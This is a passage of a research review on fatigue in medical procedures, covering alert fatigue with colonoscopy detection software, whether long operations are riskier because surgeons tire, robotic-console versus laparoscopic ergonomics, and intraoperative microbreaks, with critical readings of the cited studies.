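The idea is plausible because CADe raises many false alerts. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, the software marked something in all 511 patients who had no polyps. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) cites 26 or 27 false alerts per colonoscopy, most of them brief. At that rate, an endoscopist would see about 80 by the end of the third colonoscopy.

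Some evidence suggests that false alarms reduce the benefit of CADe. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* followed about 3,000 patients. Both systems could detect every polyp, but only the one with fewer false alarms significantly improved the ADR. The systems may differ in other ways, and the result concerns their overall effect, not how it changes during the day.

Barkun and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists, who said that false alarms reduced their trust, increased their mental effort and sometimes led them to switch CADe off. Early-career endoscopists often responded to every alert and did not feel overloaded, while most late-career endoscopists found the alerts overwhelming and stopped using the software. This suggests that people learn to discount alerts over months of use, which is different from tiring of them over a single morning.

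The Montreal abstract contains some evidence against alert fatigue. Huang and colleagues calculated how much detection improved with each extra minute of withdrawal. If endoscopists had been ignoring more alerts later on, each extra minute with CADe should have improved detection less. The improvement with CADe was nearly the same early (10.5%) and late (10.1%), while without CADe it fell from 21.6% to 15.3%.

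Alternatively, endoscopists may come to rely on the boxes and search less carefully themselves. Researchers could distinguish this over-reliance from alert fatigue by reviewing recordings. If alert fatigue were the cause, endoscopists would ignore more of the marked polyps in later procedures. If over-reliance were the cause, they would keep responding to the boxes but miss more of the polyps that the software did not mark. A trial could also compare software that raises many false alarms with software that raises few, across a full day. *Advanced computer-aided detection system exhibits no more false positives than experienced endoscopists* describes software that might suit the low-false-alarm group, though the comparison used still images.

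### From steering a camera to watching a robot

Like an endoscopist, a surgeon who supervises a robot would search a moving image for things that are easy to miss, and may receive alerts from software. If false alarms make endoscopists less responsive, they could do the same to surgeons.

But an endoscopist also steers the instrument. They can slow down, wash the bowel wall or go back for a second look, which may help keep them alert. They search for only about 7 to 12 minutes at a time, with a change of patient in between. In Denmark and Montreal, they also found an adenoma in roughly four to six patients out of ten, whereas a surgeon might supervise many operations without having to take over. Steady detection through a day of colonoscopies is therefore weak evidence that a surgeon could stay attentive through hours of watching.

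The declines researchers did find may not apply to a surgeon watching a robot operate either. Some of them probably reflect endoscopists hurrying, which a surgeon can't do if the robot sets the pace. The remedy that held up best in Wuhan is also hard to transfer, because it corrected how the endoscopist moved the camera, and a surgeon who is only watching makes no movements to correct.

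## Are long operations riskier because surgeons tire?

Patients who have longer operations have more complications. Surgeons' fatigue may contribute, but nobody has shown how much, because most of what makes an operation long also makes it riskier.

### How much riskier are long operations?

Cheng, Clymer and colleagues (2018) pooled 66 observational studies from many surgical specialties in *Prolonged operative duration is associated with complications*. The likelihood of a complication rose by 14% with every extra 30 minutes, and it roughly doubled in operations that exceeded thresholds of two hours or more. If the 14% compounds, two extra hours would raise the likelihood by about 69% (1.14⁴ = 1.69). They concluded that surgeons, hospitals and policymakers should all aim for shorter operations, but this would help patients only if duration itself causes some of the complications.

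In *Quick and Short*, Arda, Panossian and colleagues (2026) found a similar association in 264,213 emergency operations from an American registry of surgical outcomes. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and whether the surgery was open or keyhole, the odds of infection were 1.99 times as high when the operation took more than two hours (95% confidence interval 1.91 to 2.08). *Identification of an operative time threshold* (2025) reports that the adjusted odds of a complication were 3.5 times as high when spinal fusion operations lasted 215 minutes or more.

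The association is much weaker in some groups. *Risk of complications with prolonged operative time in morbidly obese patients* covers about 34,000 planned knee replacements. Surface wound infections followed 1.0% of operations shorter than an hour and 1.1% of those longer than two hours. After adjustment, longer operations were not significantly associated with wound infections or clots in the lungs. Clots in the leg were three times as common after the longest operations, but that figure is unadjusted. All these patients were very obese and had the same procedure, so their operations probably differed less in difficulty than those in a mixed registry. The complications were also so rare that the study could have missed a moderate increase.

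### What else makes an operation long?

Difficult anatomy or advanced disease can lengthen an operation and also harm the patient. *Risk Factors Related to Operative Duration and Their Relationship With Clinical Outcomes*, a study of children who had bile duct cysts removed, treats a long operation as a sign of surgical difficulty. The children who had longer operations also lost more blood. Obesity can also lengthen an operation and add to its risk, because the surgeon has to work through more tissue and the patient is more prone to infection.

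An inexperienced surgeon may also take longer, which may or may not mean worse results. *Outcomes and component-positioning in total knee arthroplasty* (Goto, Katsuragawa and Miyamoto, 2020) reports on 19 patients who each had one knee replaced by a supervisor and the other by a trainee. The trainees took 124 minutes on average and the supervisor 92.5, yet the knees bent equally far afterwards. The supervisor had taken the knee in worse condition, which may have hidden some difference in skill, but the extra half hour did no obvious harm in this small group.

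A complication can make an operation longer. If a surgeon tears a vein, stopping the bleeding may take an hour, and the patient may need a transfusion. The record will show a long operation with a complication, although the length didn't cause the bleeding. This reverse causation can affect any study that counts events during surgery as outcomes. The spinal study, for example, counted the need for a transfusion as a complication.

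A long operation can also harm the patient directly, even if the surgeon isn't tired. *Impact of operation duration on short-term and long-term prognosis*, a study of colorectal cancer surgery, lists several ways this could happen. The wound is exposed to microbes for longer while the antibiotics given beforehand wear off. Blood pools and becomes more likely to clot. The immune system is suppressed for longer, and the bowel takes longer to recover. The patient is usually under anesthesia for longer too. The study also lists surgical team fatigue, but did not separate it from the other causes. If exposure and clotting explain most of the harm, a better-rested surgeon would help the patient only by operating faster.

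Fatigue could make an operation longer, since sleep-deprived surgeons often slow down on simulators. In that case the surgeon was tired before the operation began, and hours spent operating are a poor measure of fatigue.

### How difficulty alone can make long operations look dangerous

Suppose a hospital does 1,000 operations, of which 800 are straightforward and 200 are difficult. Its surgeons never tire, and complications follow 5% of the straightforward operations and 20% of the difficult ones, however long they take. The table shows the number of operations with complications.

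| Type of operation | Under three hours | Three hours or more |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 36 of 720 (5%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Difficult | 8 of 40 (20%) | 32 of 160 (20%) |
| All operations | 44 of 760 (5.8%) | 36 of 240 (15%) |

Long operations appear 2.6 times as risky as short ones, but only because two thirds of the long ones are difficult. Among operations of equal difficulty, long ones are no riskier than short ones.

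Researchers can make that comparison only if the records show which operations were difficult. Suppose they can identify half of the difficult cases, for example from the patient's weight or diagnosis, and the other half look straightforward in the records. Among the 900 operations that look straightforward, complications follow 5.4% of the short ones and 12.5% of the long ones. A standard weighted average across the two recorded categories gives a relative risk of 1.9, so long operations would still look nearly twice as risky after adjustment in a hospital where duration had no effect.

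### What adjustment removes and what it leaves

Figures from the study by Arda and colleagues imply that infections followed about 19% of operations longer than two hours and 8% of shorter ones, an unadjusted odds ratio of 2.8. Adjusting for age, other illnesses and the surgical approach reduced the ratio to 1.99, so these factors explained part of the association. Unrecorded differences may explain more of it.

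Registries usually record the type of procedure and the patient's age, weight and long-term illnesses. They are less likely to record dense scarring, a tumour stuck to a major vessel or a burst appendix that is hard to find. These problems often make one operation take twice as long as another of the same type.

Comparing individual procedures suggests that difficulty explains the added risk of long operations better than fatigue does. Arda and colleagues found that the odds of infection were 2.06 times as high when an appendix removal exceeded two hours. For exploratory laparotomy, in which the surgeon opens the abdomen to find the problem, the odds were 1.45 times as high, and the two confidence intervals don't overlap. Two hours should tire a surgeon about as much in either operation. But an appendix removal usually takes well under two hours, so a longer one suggests a difficult operation,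 while two hours is fairly ordinary for a laparotomy.

Rottenstreich, Sela and colleagues (2018), in *Prolonged operative time of repeat cesarean is a risk marker*, counted a repeat caesarean as long if it exceeded the 90th percentile of that surgeon's own times. This prevents habitually slow surgeons from dominating the "long" group. It does not remove differences between patients, such as scarring from earlier caesareans, and may make them more prominent, because an operation that is long by a surgeon's own standards is likely to have been a hard one.

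Adjusting for more variables can make an estimate of fatigue's effect less accurate. Adjusting for blood loss, for example, would remove some of the distortion caused by difficult cases, but if tired surgeons cause more bleeding, it would also remove part of the effect researchers are looking for. Researchers should adjust for factors present before the first incision and be wary of adjusting for anything that happened after it.

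### Overlapping surgery

Overlapping surgery occasionally makes an operation run long for reasons that have little to do with the patient. One senior surgeon has patients in two operating rooms at once, and junior surgeons start the less critical parts of the second operation while the senior surgeon completes the critical parts of the first (Pandit, Ramachandran and Pandit, 2022, *Double trouble with double-booking*). The aim is to avoid idle time between cases. The practice is controversial, and Massachusetts General Hospital paid more than $33 million in settlements over it, without liability.

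The Harvard Gazette's *Overlapping surgeries mostly safe* (2019) describes an analysis of 66,430 operations at eight American centres, including joint replacements, spinal and brain surgery, and coronary bypass. The researchers compared each surgeon's overlapping operations with that surgeon's other operations. About one operation in eight overlapped another for at least an hour, or for its whole length if it took less than an hour.

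Overlapping operations lasted 204 minutes on average, compared with 173 minutes for non-overlapping ones. In-hospital mortality was 1.9% with overlap and 1.6% without, and complication rates were 12.8% and 11.8%. Neither difference was statistically significant after adjustment. The confidence interval for the difference in complication rates ran from 0.1 percentage points lower with overlap to 1.9 points higher.

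The study can't distinguish between an extra half hour doing no harm and it doing all the harm implied by Cheng and colleagues' meta-analysis. If the 14% increase they found were entirely causal, an extra half hour would raise a complication rate of 11.8% to between 13.2% and 13.5%, depending on whether the 14% applies to odds or to risk. The study's interval includes both that increase, of 1.4 to 1.7 points, and zero.

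Some patients did fare worse with overlapping surgery. Among those at high risk before surgery, 5.8% died with overlap and 4.7% without, and among coronary bypass patients, 4.0% died with overlap and 2.2% without. Frail patients may tolerate extra time under anesthesia less well or need the senior surgeon's full attention more. The researchers followed patients only until they left hospital, so the results exclude any later harm.

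These results are much weaker evidence about fatigue than about duration. The patient's operation lasted half an hour longer, but the senior surgeon may have spent that time in the other room. Overlap might tire surgeons more because they have two patients at once, or less because they delegate the opening and closing. In *Comment on Impact of the Percentage of Overlapping Surgery on Patient Outcomes*, Lynde, Mlaver and colleagues (2023) object that nobody knows what work overlapped in a different study, of 87,000 operations, or how well trained the people doing it were. Without that information, the surgeon's working hours are unknown. Surgeons may also have chosen simpler cases for overlap.

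### Does performance change within one operation?

A more direct test would track the same surgeon's errors, instrument movements or video ratings hour by hour through real operations, but no published study appears to have done this.

Some claims about when fatigue begins sound more precise than their evidence. Wong and Crowe (2024), in *Cognitive ergonomics and robotic surgery*, write that fatigue typically sets in as surgery approaches four hours and that it impairs judgement. They cite a 2006 paper about the ailments surgeons develop from keyhole surgery, not a study that measured a rise in errors at the fourth hour.

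*Manual Video-Based Skill Assessment Does Not Predict Postoperative Outcomes* (Favazza, Rubinov and colleagues, 2026) studied 164 robotic operations on the upper gut, liver and pancreas. Expert surgeons scored short video segments of each operation from 5 to 25, without knowing who had operated. Operations of 270 minutes or more averaged 19.7, and shorter ones averaged 20.2. Because each operation has a single overall score, the results can't show whether performance declined during the operation. The difference might reflect less skilled surgeons or harder cases. Patients in the longer group were also much more likely to have had treatment such as chemotherapy before surgery (42% against 11%).

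In that study of 164 operations, the odds of a complication rose by 0.7% with each extra minute, or about 52% per hour. The increase per minute was 1.3% among the shorter operations and a nonsignificant 0.2% among the longer ones. If fatigue were the main cause, risk should climb fastest in the later hours. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is only weak evidence that fatigue isn't the main cause.

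Instrument movements are hard to interpret as signs of fatigue because the surgeon's task changes during an operation. A surgeon may spend the first hour freeing the bowel and the fifth joining it. *Quantifying surgical complexity* (2026), a study of how smoothly instruments move during gallbladder removal, classed an operation as complex when a key step took much longer than that surgeon's average. If movements are jerkier in such operations, the cause could be inflamed tissue, fatigue or both.

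Replacing both knees in one session partly avoids this problem, because the surgeon does the same operation twice. In a series of 451 patients, the leg was more than three degrees out of line after 9.0% of first replacements and 16.1% of second ones. But fatigue may not explain the difference, because the right knee always came first, a different team assisted with the second, and the first team was still closing the other leg in the same cramped space. A year later, patients' two knees worked equally well.

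A smaller comparison included patients who had their two knees replaced on separate occasions. The second knee was out of alignment in 49% of patients who had both replaced in one session, compared with 28% of those who had separate operations. This difference is weak evidence of fatigue because the single-session rate had hardly changed between the first knee and the second, from 45% to 49%. In the other group, it had fallen from 54% to 28%, perhaps because surgeons had learned something from the first result. The groups had only 87 and 72 patients, so chance may also have played a part.

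The clearest hour-by-hour data come from a simulator study. In *The impact of tiredness on virtual reality robotic surgical skills*, Cumpanas, Bardan and colleagues (2020) had 15 surgeons practise for four hours, with a five-minute break after each hour. The surgeons repeated three test exercises at the start and end of every hour. They began in the morning and postponed the session if they had worked the night before, which largely separates the effects of time on task from those of sleep loss.

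The surgeons improved at first, then became slower and less efficient in their movements, and by the end their overall scores were significantly worse on all three exercises. The paper is inconsistent about whether the decline began during the second hour or after it, and scores did not change significantly in any single hour. Collisions between instruments did not increase on the two harder exercises. None of the surgeons had experience with real robotic surgery, and four hours of exercises with no patient may bore people in a way that an operation would not. The study shows that performance can fall within a few hours without sleep loss, but how much it would fall in an operating room is unknown.

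### Separating the surgeon's hours from the patient's

To isolate fatigue, researchers would have to vary how long the surgeon has been working while keeping the patient's time in surgery the same. They could choose a long operation with a well-defined critical step, such as a join in the bowel, and assign two attending surgeons to each patient, with one designated to do that step. A random draw before surgery would decide whether the designated surgeon also does the opening hours or takes over from the other surgeon just before the critical step. Independent experts would then score video of that step without knowing who did the opening hours.

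Randomisation would balance scarring, obesity and other sources of difficulty, whether or not anyone had recorded them. Both groups of patients would have had similar anaesthesia and wound exposure by the critical step. However, a surgeon who did the opening hours would know the patient's anatomy better than a replacement would, and changing surgeons mid-operation has its own risks. These differences could hide some harm caused by fatigue. A thorough briefing would reduce the problem but not remove it.

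About 50 operations in each group would usually be enough to detect a half-point difference in video scores, if the scores varied as much as those in the study by Favazza and colleagues. Detecting a rise in complications from 12% to 14% would take about 4,400 in each group. The smaller trial is the practical one to run first, although a lower score would not prove harm to patients. Favazza and colleagues found no significant relationship between video scores and complications, so the researchers would also need to check the join, for example by testing it for leaks.

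## Is operating from a robotic console less tiring than laparoscopy?

Operating from a robotic console is usually easier on a surgeon's arms and shoulders than laparoscopy, but it can be harder on the lower back, neck and fingers. The evidence on mental workload is mixed. No published study appears to show that the physical relief keeps surgeons more attentive or prevents errors late in a long operation.

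### Standing and sitting

In laparoscopy, the surgeon stands beside the patient. The long, rigid instruments pivot where they enter the body, so the surgeon often has to raise an arm or twist a wrist to position the tip. Many surgeons hold their dominant arm away from the body for long stretches. Those who use a foot pedal also put most of their weight on the other leg and twist their trunk to compensate.

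In robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console away from the patient and moves two hand controllers, and the robot's arms copy the movements inside the body. The surgeon's forearms rest on a bar. On the widely used da Vinci system, the surgeon puts the thumb and index finger of each hand into loops and pinches them to close an instrument. If the hands drift into an awkward position, the surgeon can press a clutch and bring them back without moving the instruments.

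The da Vinci has a "closed" console, where the surgeon leans forward and looks into a viewer. At an "open" console, such as the Versius's, the surgeon looks at a screen, often through 3D glasses, and can move their head freely.

The assistant still stands at the operating table. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* reports that assistants experience more physical strain in robotic surgery than in laparoscopy, because they have to work around the robot's arms.

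### How researchers measure strain

Electromyography (EMG) records a muscle's electrical activity through sensors on the skin. Researchers usually express this activity as a percentage of the level reached during the person's strongest possible contraction. They also measure the "static" load, the level that the muscle exceeds 90% of the time, because a muscle that never rests can become painful even if it is doing little work. High activity shows effort, which isn't the same as fatigue, but as a muscle tires, its signal shifts towards lower frequencies.

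Cameras or motion sensors measure posture, and researchers convert the joint angles into a risk score. The Rapid Upper Limb Assessment (RULA) runs from 1 to 7 and the Rapid Entire Body Assessment (REBA) from 1 to 15. Higher scores mean greater risk. Surgeons can also rate their own exertion from 0 to 10 on the Borg scale. The NASA Task Load Index, a workload questionnaire, covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration.

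### Which parts of the body benefit?

*A systematic review of ergonomic and muscular strain in surgeons* (Cooper, Lau and Mohan, 2025) compared 530 laparoscopic and 535 robotic operations from 16 studies. Of the 508 surgeons in these studies, 403 only answered surveys, and three studies measured only one surgeon each. Surgeons' muscles were generally less active in robotic surgery. The table gives some of the review's results by body part.

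| Body region | Easier at the console | Harder at the console |
|---|---|---|
| Neck and shoulders | Static muscle load 33% to 61% lower (12 gynecologists) | Shoulder muscles more active (16 surgeons from several specialties); neck bent further forward (5 gynecologists) |
| Forearms and fingers | Forearm muscles less active (13 colorectal surgeons) | More static load on the muscle that straightens the fingers (5 gynecologists) |
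| Lower back | Less discomfort as operations went on (24 surgeons, 170 operations) | More exertion at every time point (5 surgeons, 134 kidney operations); muscles more active (12 gynecologists) |
| Legs | Less exertion (12 gynecologists) | No disadvantage reported |

The console's clearest disadvantage is its effect on the lower back, although not every study found one. Surgeons lean forward to reach the viewer, and one team saw surgeons' wheeled chairs gradually roll away from the console as they concentrated. *Correlation Study and Predictive Modelling of Ergonomic Parameters in Robotic-Assisted Laparoscopic Surgery* reports that the back bends further at the console than in laparoscopy, but usually by less than 15 degrees. If this posture causes pain, it is probably because surgeons hold it for hours.

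Surveys also suggest that the console reduces pain but doesn't eliminate it. *Redefining surgical ergonomics*, a review of urological surgery, cites a study in which 23% of urologists had neck or back pain with robotic surgery, compared with 50% with open surgery and 56% with laparoscopy. In another study, finger pain was the most common complaint after robotic surgery, affecting more than 10% of surgeons. Surgeons may choose a method partly because of existing pain, so these figures don't show how much pain each method causes.

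Eye fatigue is another common complaint among robotic surgeons, along with neck stiffness and finger fatigue, according to a survey cited in *Localized Muscular Fatigue in Robotic-Assisted Laparoscopic Surgery*. But *Minimally invasive Distal Pancreatectomy eRgonOMic analysis*, a study of pancreatic surgery, found more visual strain with laparoscopy, so the console isn't necessarily worse for the eyes.

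Muscle recordings generally favour the robot, but not in every study. Davitt, Gaffney and colleagues (2026), in *Electromyography in abdominal laparoscopic and robot-assisted laparoscopic surgery*, found 94 EMG studies, but only 12 compared the two methods directly. They say these comparisons consistently favour the robot, but warn that the evidence is limited. However, one study they list found signs of fatigue in the robotic group's neck-to-shoulder and finger muscles, where the signal's frequency fell by 3% to 27%, and no significant fall in the laparoscopic group.

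### Does the console feel easier than it is?

A small study suggests that operating from a robotic console may be less tiring than laparoscopy. For *Ergonomic strain of robotic-assisted versus laparoscopic inguinal hernia repair (ESRALI)* (2025), Valorenzos, Nielsen and colleagues recruited four surgeons who had each done more than 100 groin hernia repairs with each method. Each surgeon did two robotic and two laparoscopic repairs while wearing muscle and motion sensors.

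The surgeons rated their exertion at 1.5 out of 10 after robotic repairs and 3.0 after laparoscopic ones, but the sensor measurements did not show this advantage. The median RULA posture score was 3 with both methods, and two muscle measurements were worse at the console. Median activity in the right upper trapezius, which runs from the neck to the shoulder, was 9.6% of maximum at the console and 5.4% during laparoscopy. The static load on the left lower back was 7.0% at the console, compared with 4.1%.

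Those two muscle differences could easily be due to chance. Both had p-values of 0.016, just under the significance threshold of 0.017 that Valorenzos and colleagues used. But they made 24 muscle comparisons, and a full correction for that many would have lowered the threshold to about 0.002. The surgeons' ratings may reflect something real that the muscle sensors missed, since none were on the legs.

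### What randomised trials found

Dixon, Vitish-Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic assisted surgery reduces ergonomic risk during minimally invasive colorectal resection*, randomly assigned 60 patients to bowel surgery with the Versius robot or by laparoscopy. They photographed the surgeon every two minutes to score posture on the REBA scale. The median score was 3 with the robot (low injury risk) and 5 with laparoscopy (medium risk). Workload was 32.4 out of 90 with the robot and 45.6 with laparoscopy. Physical demand was 2.1 out of 10 with the robot and 7.0 with laparoscopy, and mental demand was 4.0 and 6.3.

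Only three of the trial's six surgeons used both methods, so part of the difference may come from the surgeons rather than the methods. The surgeons also knew which method they were using when they rated their workload.

Trials of hernia repair are less favourable to the robot. *Surgeon task load, ergonomics, and clinical outcomes* (Rümmele-Vogt, Süsstrunk and colleagues, 2026) pooled three trials that measured workload. The robot lowered the workload score by 15.6 points in one trial and by 3.1 in another, and raised it by 5.8 in the third. The pooled reduction was 4.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.8 points lower to 7.8 higher. The trial with the largest benefit compared the robot with a different laparoscopic technique, which may be harder in some patients.

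Two hernia trials compared surgeons' posture at a robotic console with their posture during laparoscopy. One used the closed da Vinci console and found no significant difference in overall RULA scores, although left arm posture was slightly worse at the console. The other used the open Versius console and found a median REBA score of 3, compared with 5 for laparoscopy (lower scores are better). Rümmele-Vogt and colleagues suggest that the open console or greater experience with robots may explain why the trials' results differed.

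The choice of score may also explain why the results differ. Cooper and colleagues point out that REBA automatically gives surgeons a worse score for standing. Both trials that favoured the Versius used REBA, whereas the da Vinci trial and the study by Valorenzos and colleagues used RULA and found little difference. This can't be the whole explanation, because an observational study of 13 colorectal surgeons found better RULA scores with the robot.

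### Better consoles and better settings

An open console seems to be easier on the neck than a closed one. In *Evaluation of ergonomics using the DEXTER® Robotic Surgery System*, Krauss, Krones and colleagues (2026) photographed surgeons every two seconds during 40 operations at an open console. Their necks bent forward by 21.9 degrees on average, compared with 33.4 degrees in 33 earlier operations at a closed da Vinci console. The recommended range is 10 to 15 degrees, so surgeons bent their necks too far on average at both consoles. The comparison was not randomised, and the earlier operations were on the oesophagus, while the later ones were hernia repairs, gallbladder removals and gynecological procedures.

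Adjusting the existing console can also improve posture. *Ergonomic interventions to reduce upper limb musculoskeletal pain during robotic surgery* (Wong, Parkes and Crowe, 2024) describes a study of six surgeons performing 18 hysterectomies. When the surgeons used their own settings, their right upper arms were in a moderate- or high-risk position 15.5% of the time. After an expert adjusted the chair, viewer, armrest and pedals, this fell to 0.9%. Surgeons may rarely make such changes themselves. In an Australian survey that Cooper and colleagues review, only 24% of robotic surgeons adjusted the seat height.

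Better posture does not always improve comfort. Wong and colleagues report that instruction improved 26 junior doctors' RULA posture scores on a robotic simulator but did not significantly improve their comfort. In another study, 42 surgeons and trainees reported less pain after online or in-person training, but the study apparently had no untrained comparison group. Special chairs made no consistent difference to six surgeons' posture or shoulder muscle activity.

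The evidence for exercise is stronger, though not specific to robotic surgeons. In a randomised trial that Wong and colleagues describe, 53% of surgeons who did supervised exercises had lower back symptoms after six months, compared with 72% of those who did not. Symptoms in the shoulders, elbows and hands did not improve significantly. Heierli, Grass and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Impact of Intraoperative Ergonomic Microbreaks on Surgeons' Well‐Being and Performance* that stretching during the operation may also relieve pain.

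### Is the mind less tired too?

A surgeon can be comfortable without being alert. Workload questionnaires don't reliably measure alertness, because a low score could mean that the surgeon had attention to spare or that the work was too dull to hold it. Surgeons also usually fill them in once, after the operation, so the answers can't show whether attention faded in the final hour.

The findings conflict even on workload. Wong and Crowe cite a review in which seven of ten observational studies found less mental load with the robot. However, surgeons with only laparoscopic experience found the robot more demanding, while those experienced in both found it less demanding. For *Save our surgeons (SOS)* (2022), Krämer, Neis and colleagues had five gynecologists each perform four robotic and four laparoscopic hysterectomies. Cooper and colleagues report that the gynecologists found the robotic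 operations less physically but more mentally demanding.

Shugaba, Subar and colleagues (2023), in *Surgical Stress*, recorded muscle and brain activity together in thirteen surgeons during real operations, some using the robot and others laparoscopy. The surgeons using the robot worked their back and neck muscles less, but they also had less alpha activity, a brain rhythm that weakens when people pay close attention. The researchers concluded that robotic surgery is more mentally demanding.

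The brain recordings only weakly support that conclusion. Different surgeons used each method, often for different operations, and the laparoscopic surgeons had about twice as much experience (8 years versus 4). Alpha activity fell in both groups once surgery began, by amounts that did not differ significantly. The robotic group also had lower power in every other frequency band. This pattern could reflect lasting differences between the two groups of surgeons, or differences in how well the sensors picked up their signals.

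### Does less strain help late in an operation?

Relieving muscle strain could plausibly free up attention in two ways. A tired muscle takes more effort to control, and a surgeon who doesn't have to think about posture may have more attention for the patient. Shugaba and colleagues found a hint of such a link in the laparoscopic group, where surgeons whose right trapezius worked harder also showed a larger drop in alpha activity. But this result was exploratory and doesn't show that relieving the muscle would free up attention.

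The physical relief of working at a console seems to matter more as an operation goes on. In a study of 369 gynecological operations that Cooper and colleagues review, surgeons' hands, arms, necks and legs grew more tired over time during laparoscopy but not during robotic surgery. Yet the surgeons thought they had performed better in laparoscopy. In another study, a single surgeon's grip weakened after two hours of laparoscopy but not after two hours at the console. Cooper and colleagues report no difference in that surgeon's dexterity, while Wong and colleagues report that it fell during laparoscopy.

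Agarwal, Ang and Wong (2026), in *Enhancing Cognitive Ergonomics in Robotic Surgery*, warn that performance deteriorates after about two hours at a console. They appear to rely on the four-hour simulator experiment by Cumpanas and colleagues, which had no laparoscopic group and so can't show whether surgeons would tire sooner doing laparoscopy.

The trial by Dixon and colleagues would have been a good opportunity to test attention late in surgery, because its operations averaged 297 minutes with the robot and 264 without it. Short reaction tests, or blinded scoring of errors in the first and last hours, could have shown whether the more comfortable surgeons stayed more attentive.

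### Could a surgeon be too comfortable?

People tend to perform best at a moderate level of arousal, and simple tasks require more arousal than difficult ones. Sitting comfortably might therefore help during a difficult dissection but make it easier for attention to drift during a routine one. Song, Vemana and colleagues (2013) suggest in *The second “time-out”* that robotic surgeons may lose track of time because they sit comfortably away from the patient. They propose that the whole team stop three to four hours into an operation to check the patient's position, the progress of the surgery and whether anyone needs a break. They offered this as an expert suggestion and did not measure arousal.

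Heart-rate measurements are hard to interpret. Wong and Crowe cite a study in which these measurements indicated less fatigue with the robot, although surgeons' own workload ratings did not differ. Sitting by itself lowers the heart rate, so a lower rate could reflect posture, less stress or lower alertness. Taken at face value, Shugaba and colleagues' brain recordings would suggest that robotic surgeons pay closer attention.

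Separation from the team may reduce the surgeon's awareness of the room without causing sleepiness. In *Robotic Surgery from a Gynaecological Oncology Perspective*, 32% of 152 surgeons said robotic surgery had harmed their situational awareness compared with laparoscopy. Those with more years of robotic experience were less likely to say so. Observers in the trial by Dixon and colleagues found no difference in the surgical team's situational awareness, but that trial used an open console, which lets the surgeon see and hear the team more easily.

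In all these studies, the surgeon was still moving the instruments, so the results can't show how quickly passive fatigue would develop at a console.

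## Do short breaks during an operation help?

Short breaks probably ease surgeons' aches during long operations. They may also help surgeons concentrate, but the evidence for this comes mainly from one small trial and from surgeons' own impressions. Researchers have barely tested whether patients benefit.

### What a microbreak involves

During a microbreak, the surgeon stops for up to five minutes without leaving the sterile field. Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, offers a free web app called OR-Stretch that guides these breaks in operations of two hours or more. A team member outside the sterile field runs the app. A harp sounds when a break is due, and the surgeon follows a 70-second video of stretches.

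A trial in Texas uses breaks of 1.5 to 2 minutes. According to a clinical trials website (Syfrah, 2023), surgeons use the breaks to tuck in the chin, turn the neck, open the chest and shoulders, squat while twisting the trunk, and bend forward. They take each break at a safe moment, skip it if there isn't one, and stop stretching if the patient needs them.

During a break, the surgeon usually just stops operating, and nothing else is done to the patient. *Interventions to improve ergonomics in the operating theatre* (Koshy, Syed and colleagues, 2020) describes one trial in which surgeons turned away from the patient for 30 seconds. In a German trial of keyhole surgery on children, the team stopped operating and also let out the gas that inflates the abdomen.

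Wong and colleagues point out that surgeons at a robotic console can stretch more freely because they don't wear sterile gowns. But Mayo Clinic warns that OR-Stretch is harder to use in robotic surgery, perhaps because a surgeon looking into the viewer can't see its video.

### What the trials found overall

Heierli and colleagues reviewed ten trials with 284 participants. The median break lasted 1.75 minutes and came about every 25 minutes, or roughly 15 minutes of rest in a four-hour operation. Six trials found that breaks improved at least one outcome, and none of the five that measured operating time found that breaks lengthened it.

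Most trials measured several outcomes, so an improvement in just one is weak evidence that breaks help. Heierli and colleagues also judged the risk of bias high or serious for 16 of the 26 outcomes they assessed.

The ten trials include two papers that report the same simulator experiment and two others that appear to describe one project at four medical centres. If each pair is counted as one experiment, five of the eight found an improvement. Some people may also be counted twice in the total of 284 participants.

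### Pain

Pain, discomfort or workload improved in five of the eight trials that measured them. *Intraoperative "Micro Breaks" With Targeted Stretching Enhance Surgeon Physical Function* (Park, Zahiri and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest of these trials. At four centres, 66 participants worked one ordinary day and one day with guided stretches of 1.5 to 2 minutes every 20 to 40 minutes. With the stretches, they reported less pain in the neck, back, shoulders, hands, knees and ankles after operations.

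Hallbeck, Lowndes and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of intraoperative microbreaks with exercises on surgeons*, studied 56 attending surgeons, apparently from the same project as Park and colleagues' study, and found that discomfort fell significantly only in the shoulders. The surgeons always worked the day without breaks first, and they did different operations on the two days. Park and colleagues' participants did 193 procedures without breaks and 148 with them, so the days with breaks may have been less tiring anyway.

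A more tightly controlled experiment found no benefit. In *Influence of Intraoperative Active and Passive Breaks in Simulated Minimally Invasive Procedures*, Bonsch, Seibt and colleagues (2024) had 21 people with laparoscopic experience work on a simulator for 90 minutes on each of three days. On one day they worked straight through. On the others they stopped for 2.5 minutes after each half hour of work, either to stand and rest or to stretch. The researchers randomised the order.

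Average discomfort rose from 0.1 to 0.9 on a ten-point scale, with no significant difference between the three conditions. *Intraoperative active and passive breaks during minimally invasive surgery* (Luger, Bonsch and colleagues, 2023) reports that breaks had no significant effect on muscle activity, posture or heart rate in the same experiment.

The experiment had little chance of finding an effect on discomfort. The researchers chose the number of participants to detect a difference of about 1.7 points, but people who worked without breaks ended at only 0.9, so breaks could not have reduced discomfort by more than that. Bonsch and colleagues note that surgeons have reported 2.5 to 5 points in the neck and lower back in real operations. The result is weak evidence against breaks in long operations, though it suggests that they do little in an easy 90-minute session.

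### Concentration

The best evidence on concentration is the German trial, run at Hannover Medical School and published in 2011. Seven experienced surgeons did 51 complex keyhole operations on children. Just before the first cut of each operation, a researcher opened a sealed envelope that determined whether the surgeon would work continuously or rest for five minutes after every 25 minutes of operating. The surgeons could spend the breaks as they liked.

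The main outcome was the level of stress hormones in the surgeon's saliva, which researchers collected during the operation through straws passed behind the mask. Between 55 and 100 minutes into the operation, cortisol was 22% higher in surgeons working without breaks. Before and after each operation, surgeons also spent three minutes marking target letters in rows of b's and p's. Their scores fell and their error rate rose over operations without breaks, but both held steady when they took breaks. The difference in scores was statistically significant, but the difference in errors narrowly missed significance.

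A letter test is harder to influence than an opinion, although surgeons who disliked working without breaks might have tried less hard on it. A bigger weakness is that one surgeon did nearly half of the operations. The analysis treated each operation as independent, so the results may largely reflect how that surgeon responds to breaks. Surgeons also took the test after the operation, so it can't show whether they had been missing things during it.

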